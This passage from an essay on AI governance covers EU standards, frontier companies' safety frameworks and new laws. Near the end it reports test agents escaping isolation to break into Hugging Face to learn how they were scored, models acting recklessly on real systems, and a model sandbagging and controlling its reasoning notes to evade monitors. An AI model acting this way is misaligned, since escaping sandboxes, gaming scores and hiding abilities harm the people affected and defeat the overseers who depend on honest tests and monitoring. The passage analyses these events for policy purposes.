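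The European Commission defended the arrangement in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, saying that the knowledge needed to write the standards lies mostly in industry and that Europe has regulated product safety this way since 1985. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission decides whether a finished standard gets legal effect, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

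These are real controls, but they are blunt and come late. The Commission said that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, provided the text follows proper procedure and meets the Act's requirements. It can refuse a bad standard, but another refusal would have further delayed a project that was already years behind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Commission can write binding "common specifications" only if the standards process fails. The standards were late, and according to the regulation of July 2026, the common specifications were not ready either.

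The more serious problem may be that the planned guidance on accuracy, as Gardhouse and colleagues found, sets no level at which a system is good enough to sell. Providers will decide that for themselves and, in most cases, also assess their own compliance. If the committee never writes a threshold, industry doesn't have to argue for a lenient one. But engineers may also have had honest reasons to avoid a number, because the right error rate differs between sorting job applications and controlling a power station.

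### Standards as second best

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest case for relying on private standards. They argue that critics compare standards with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist, when they should compare them with actual legislatures and agencies. They think that, by this comparison, standards written by open committees and adopted voluntarily are the best option available.

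Their strongest argument is about expertise. They cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which governments won't match, and add that knowledge of medical AI is of limited use in judging a self-driving car. Competition also helps weed out bad standards, because a company can abandon a poor voluntary standard, unlike a poor law. When Tim Berners-Lee grew tired of the IETF's slow debates in the 1990s, he and other browser developers left to form a separate body for the web, and it worked well.

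Mueller and Yoo argue that a chip maker, a model developer and a firm that builds applications want different things, so none can easily capture the process. This is true, but OSI's committees had the same balance of interests and produced too many options. Disagreement among companies also does little for people outside the industry. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a body in which civil society makes up 15% of the participants. Most of that 15% could object to a decision, and the committee could still declare consensus after considering their objections. They suggest requiring agreement within each group separately, which would give consumer groups and unions a veto that neither ISO nor the IEEE gives them. It might also slow the committees down.

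Mueller and Yoo say that private bodies can react faster than governments. They point out that the first draft of the AI Act assumed each system would have one purpose, and lawmakers had to rework it when ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. The European evidence since then counts against this argument. The Act took a little over three years to get from proposal to law. The first of its harmonised standards took just as long to get from request to publication, and standards on nine subjects were still unpublished. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that existing standards still do not adequately reflect what is distinctive about AI agents, so companies' closeness to the technology didn't keep the committee up to date either.

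Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that Europe's standards were slow because they had to fit a law, and that committees working for the market have more freedom. ISO/IEC 42001 did come out in 2023, before the Act, but partly because it doesn't address the difficult questions about how systems should perform. Mueller and Yoo concede that detailed specifications give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner, and that people writing anticipatory standards have to guess what will work. None of the AI standards has yet been quick, lasting and specific at once.

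Voluntary adoption is the other weak point. Mueller and Yoo write that standards that help products connect pay for themselves, but a standard on bias may bring a company only costs. They expect the threat of regulation to give companies a reason to adopt such standards anyway, and they think firms that moved to a committee with weaker rules would face a public backlash. The DNA makers who dropped their cheaper screening method in 2009 support this view, but most nanomaterial companies did not report despite the EPA's hints of regulation. The difference may be that a few large DNA makers had customers and officials watching them, while hardly anyone knew which companies made nanomaterials. Frontier AI developers are also few and closely watched, so the DNA comparison fits them better than it fits the thousands of firms that build products on their models.

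Standards could help or hurt small firms. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large company can steer a standard towards requirements that raise its rivals' costs. Even a standard that no company has steered this way has fixed costs, since a start-up with ten employees needs much the same policies, records and audits for ISO/IEC 42001 as a bigger company selling the same product. But regulation has fixed costs too, and without a harmonised standard the start-up would have to pay lawyers to interpret the Act. A standard is likely to favour incumbents least when it is short and free to read, but EN 18286, like most formal standards, has to be bought.

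### Standards for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending emails, buying things or running code, with little supervision. The drafters of the EU AI Act didn't have agents in mind. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think this will not be enough for agents that work faster than anyone can follow and hand tasks to one another. The drafters also assumed that a provider could assess a system before sale and expect it to behave much the same afterwards.

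American officials began work on AI agents in 2026. In January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, asked the public how to secure agents against attack. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. The same month, another NIST centre published a paper on identity, in which it asked how a computer system should recognise an agent, determine whom it is acting for and limit what it may do. For example, a bank needs to know whether a customer told an agent to move money out of an account.

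Companies had already begun to standardise the technology CAISI is working on. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. Google released a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other in April 2025. Both protocols later passed to foundations that many companies support. Like TCP/IP, they spread as free software that already worked.

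The Model Context Protocol's developers also repeated one of the internet's mistakes. Their first version had no standard way to check whether a user was allowed to reach a remote tool. They added one the following March, after four months, compared with the decades it took to repair the internet, and the protocol still had few enough users for the change to be practical. NIST's work on identity is well timed for the same reason.

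Standards for how AI agents identify themselves and connect to other systems are easier to write than standards for good behaviour. Engineers can test whether an agent presented valid credentials, and every company benefits if other companies' systems accept its credentials. Engineers have no comparable test for whether an agent will follow the intent of its instructions when a shortcut is available. CAISI can evaluate models and publish methods, but like the rest of NIST, it cannot require private companies to use those methods.

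## Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks

Standards bodies have not specified how capable an AI model may become before its maker must add stronger protections, and the companies that build the most capable models have set their own rules in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and which safeguards it will add when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, before any model had the abilities that most worried the company. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that had reached the top hacking threshold in its own framework, so there is now some evidence of how companies behave when such a rule becomes a burden.

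### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its capability thresholds on severe harms, meaning events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI works out how an AI model could help cause such a harm, and sets the threshold at the ability the model would need. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

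OpenAI can't test this directly, because it can't have novices make weapons. Its staff instead test the model for related skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and decide beforehand what score should worry them. If a model reaches that score, they may call in outside experts or run laboratory trials. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to treat the model as past the threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

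Above High is "Critical", for abilities that would create a new kind of threat with no precedent. A High model needs its main safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses different categories. Some examples from the two companies:

| Company and ability | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards against misuse before release |
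| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on the model's answers, access controls and protection against theft of the model |
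| Anthropic, automated research | Fits two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all AI development and outside review of the company's risk report |

A safety framework could avoid the mistake in the 2003 solar standard, which had no built-in trigger for a revision, because it names a condition in advance and attaches an action to it. The framework works only if the company notices when a model meets the condition and then takes the action.

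### Twenty signatures, twelve frameworks

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble the P1 to P4 rooms of the NIH Guidelines. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that limited both development and release by level of risk (AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies). OpenAI promised to release nothing it rated above "medium". Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024 and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

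A few days later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.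 Excluding these eight companies also leaves twelve of the twenty signatories.

Sixty per cent is a good result for a voluntary promise, and the twelve include the American companies with the strongest models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed. Publishing a framework is also closer to endorsing a standard than to adopting it, and a company with vague thresholds and no tests counts the same as one that has stopped work to comply.

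### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since late February 2026. ISO allows up to five years before it first reviews a standard. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, so readers can easily see which promises changed and when.

Some of the changes followed lapses that outsiders know about only because Anthropic reported them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability (Anthropic (2026)). It judged that neither lapse had put anyone at risk. It dealt with the lateness partly by changing its rule to allow six months between tests instead of three.

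On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic needed only its own board to make the change, while an ISO committee would have needed a ballot.

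The threshold for automated research has changed the most. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced both thresholds with the test of pace in the table, which it clarified in April and revised in July.

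The July revision addressed a case in which progress without AI's help would have fallen to half its old pace and AI tools make up the difference. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the total pace would be unchanged, so by Anthropic's definition the model would not have crossed the threshold. The company's reason is that a steady trend may well continue without speeding up, and it wants to catch the moment when AI starts to improve itself dramatically. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision had a sensible reason, but outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold that it changes as its models get closer to it.

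### The pause Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The rewrite ended its original promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

Anthropic described the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it withdrew the promise because it expected trouble.

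Two narrower promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a model past the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If competitors will soon have one, and Anthropic has strong evidence that they all have good safeguards, it will hold back its model until its own safeguards are at least as strong. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one of them is careless. Later versions add that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which leaves the decision with the company.

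Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written its own clause about rivals, which lets it lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

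The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If they blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked 60, OpenAI could drop to 70 and still be more protective. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had similarly described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole.

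Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had always called the policy a living document. Its promise in Seoul is harder to set aside, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic may not have technically broken that promise either.

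The argument about competitors has merit. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere, and an AI company that pauses alone has the same problem. The argument is less convincing for short delays, and the events of the following summer gave some idea of what a company loses by a short delay.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. It ran about 1,200 copies as agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

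OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models for two weeks. It also extended its monitoring and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

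Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had also got into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

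The thresholds did little to prevent this. OpenAI had not rated the model that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards throughout development. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking; the four in its February version cover known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Both companies had concentrated on what a terrorist or spy might do with a model, or what a model might do after a decision to release it, but the damage in July came from the companies' own tests.

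### Astra reaches the top threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a different model it was preparing for release (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of hacking skills. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and exploited two previously unknown flaws during it.

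OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Its framework had called for something slower:

| What the framework of April 2025 called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, and continued the rest |
| Update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after the warning |
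| Keep the risk low enough during development, whatever its plans for release | Isolated and encrypted the model, monitored it whenever it used tools, and held back its largest training run until 28 August |

OpenAI could argue that it complied, because it specified the safeguards quickly and the halt then no longer applied to work that met them. That reading is possible, but it stretches the meaning of "halt", because smaller-scale training continued while OpenAI was still working out the new requirements. The two-week training pause was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident slowed OpenAI at least as much as the threshold did. OpenAI missed its aim of updating the framework first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated back to 2023.

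OpenAI did stop valuable work, said publicly why, and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. It did so without a promise from its rivals to do the same, which weakens the case that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI remained among the leaders. Anthropic said in the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

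OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. A critical reading posted in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document set no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model itself, although OpenAI has further filters behind it. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate by which to judge whether that result is good enough.

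It is unclear who at OpenAI was responsible for the safety checks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

### Whether the tests kept up

Outside testing has since confirmed the Critical rating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded.

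The conditions favoured the attackers, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, OpenAI's threshold separated two very different levels of ability. The institute's tests kept up less well with the models. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December the hardest test could no longer show which of the two Astra models was stronger.

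Testing whether a model will behave well is harder than testing what it can do. OpenAI built traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing, though OpenAI has seen this mainly when it asked the model to do it. Six days after the release, the company added a caution that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable.

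Any rule that depends on a score has a serious problem if a model can hide an ability, because the company may conclude that the model is below the threshold and never add the safeguards. OpenAI's framework tells staff to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability when they suspect it is hiding something, but this doesn't help if they don't suspect it.

The most detailed outside assessment of whether a company's account of its own risks is reliable is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its wishes was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted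 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Yet Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. If the models' limited ability is the main reason for thinking they are safe, the review would be more useful before they cross that threshold.

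### From company policy to law

Governments have started to give these frameworks legal force, mostly by requiring companies to have one and follow it. GovAI writes that the companies' documents served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories write and follow a framework, assess named risks and report serious incidents | They can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
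| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework, follow it, explain changes within 30 days and normally report serious incidents within 15 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None in law, since the commitments are voluntary |

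The EU Code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. But it was ready in July 2025, when the standards for high-risk systems were still drafts. It also limits a company's freedom to choose which dangers to consider. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and three months later the Code listed harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused.

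Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for breaking its own rules, but the company still writes them, so it could avoid penalties by promising less. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is small.

California's SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI sets its thresholds far higher, at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Partly because of such differences, Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with the law in separate documents. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it handles SB 53's definitions elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the laws of California and Europe. Its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go "beyond current legal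 requirements".

This split appears to leave the most important promises outside the law. A state can hold OpenAI to its compliance document, but the instruction to halt development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite when it likes. Courts may narrow the gap. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A judge could find that reasonable care required more than any framework did, much as Learned Hand found that it required tugs to carry radios when industry custom did not.

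The federal government has so far relied on agreement with the companies. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must have their safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and that the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. For the first month, the auditors may have only the companies' own rules to check against, and auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are in much the same position. But the accord's auditors will be able to ask for evidence that the public never sees, which is what made METR's review useful.

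### Too weak, or a way to shut out rivals?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories argue that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026), the organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral pauses. Within a week, more than 1,000 people who disagree about much else in AI policy had signed.

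Their complaint about the pause is well founded. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. But the statement singles out the company that had promised most. OpenAI's framework already had its clause about rivals, and a company that had promised nothing in 2023 would have had nothing to withdraw. If critics punish only the companies that retreat from strict rules, others will learn to write loose ones.

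Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to impose the rules on every developer. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposal fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, since a law that binds every developer would remove the fear of stopping alone. However, Anthropic gives up little by asking, and it is free to continue until Congress acts.

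David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs people to write risk reports and run tests, so making this work compulsory would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. The fixed costs of audits would add to that advantage, as they could in DNA screening.

The details of Amodei's plan only partly support the charge. The waiting period would most burden the leading company and give its rivals two or three months to catch up. Government power to block training would affect the handful of companies able to train the largest models, including Anthropic. The risk assessments and outside tests, however, could give a leading company an advantage. California has already shown one way to limit that advantage by reserving its strictest duties for the largest developers.
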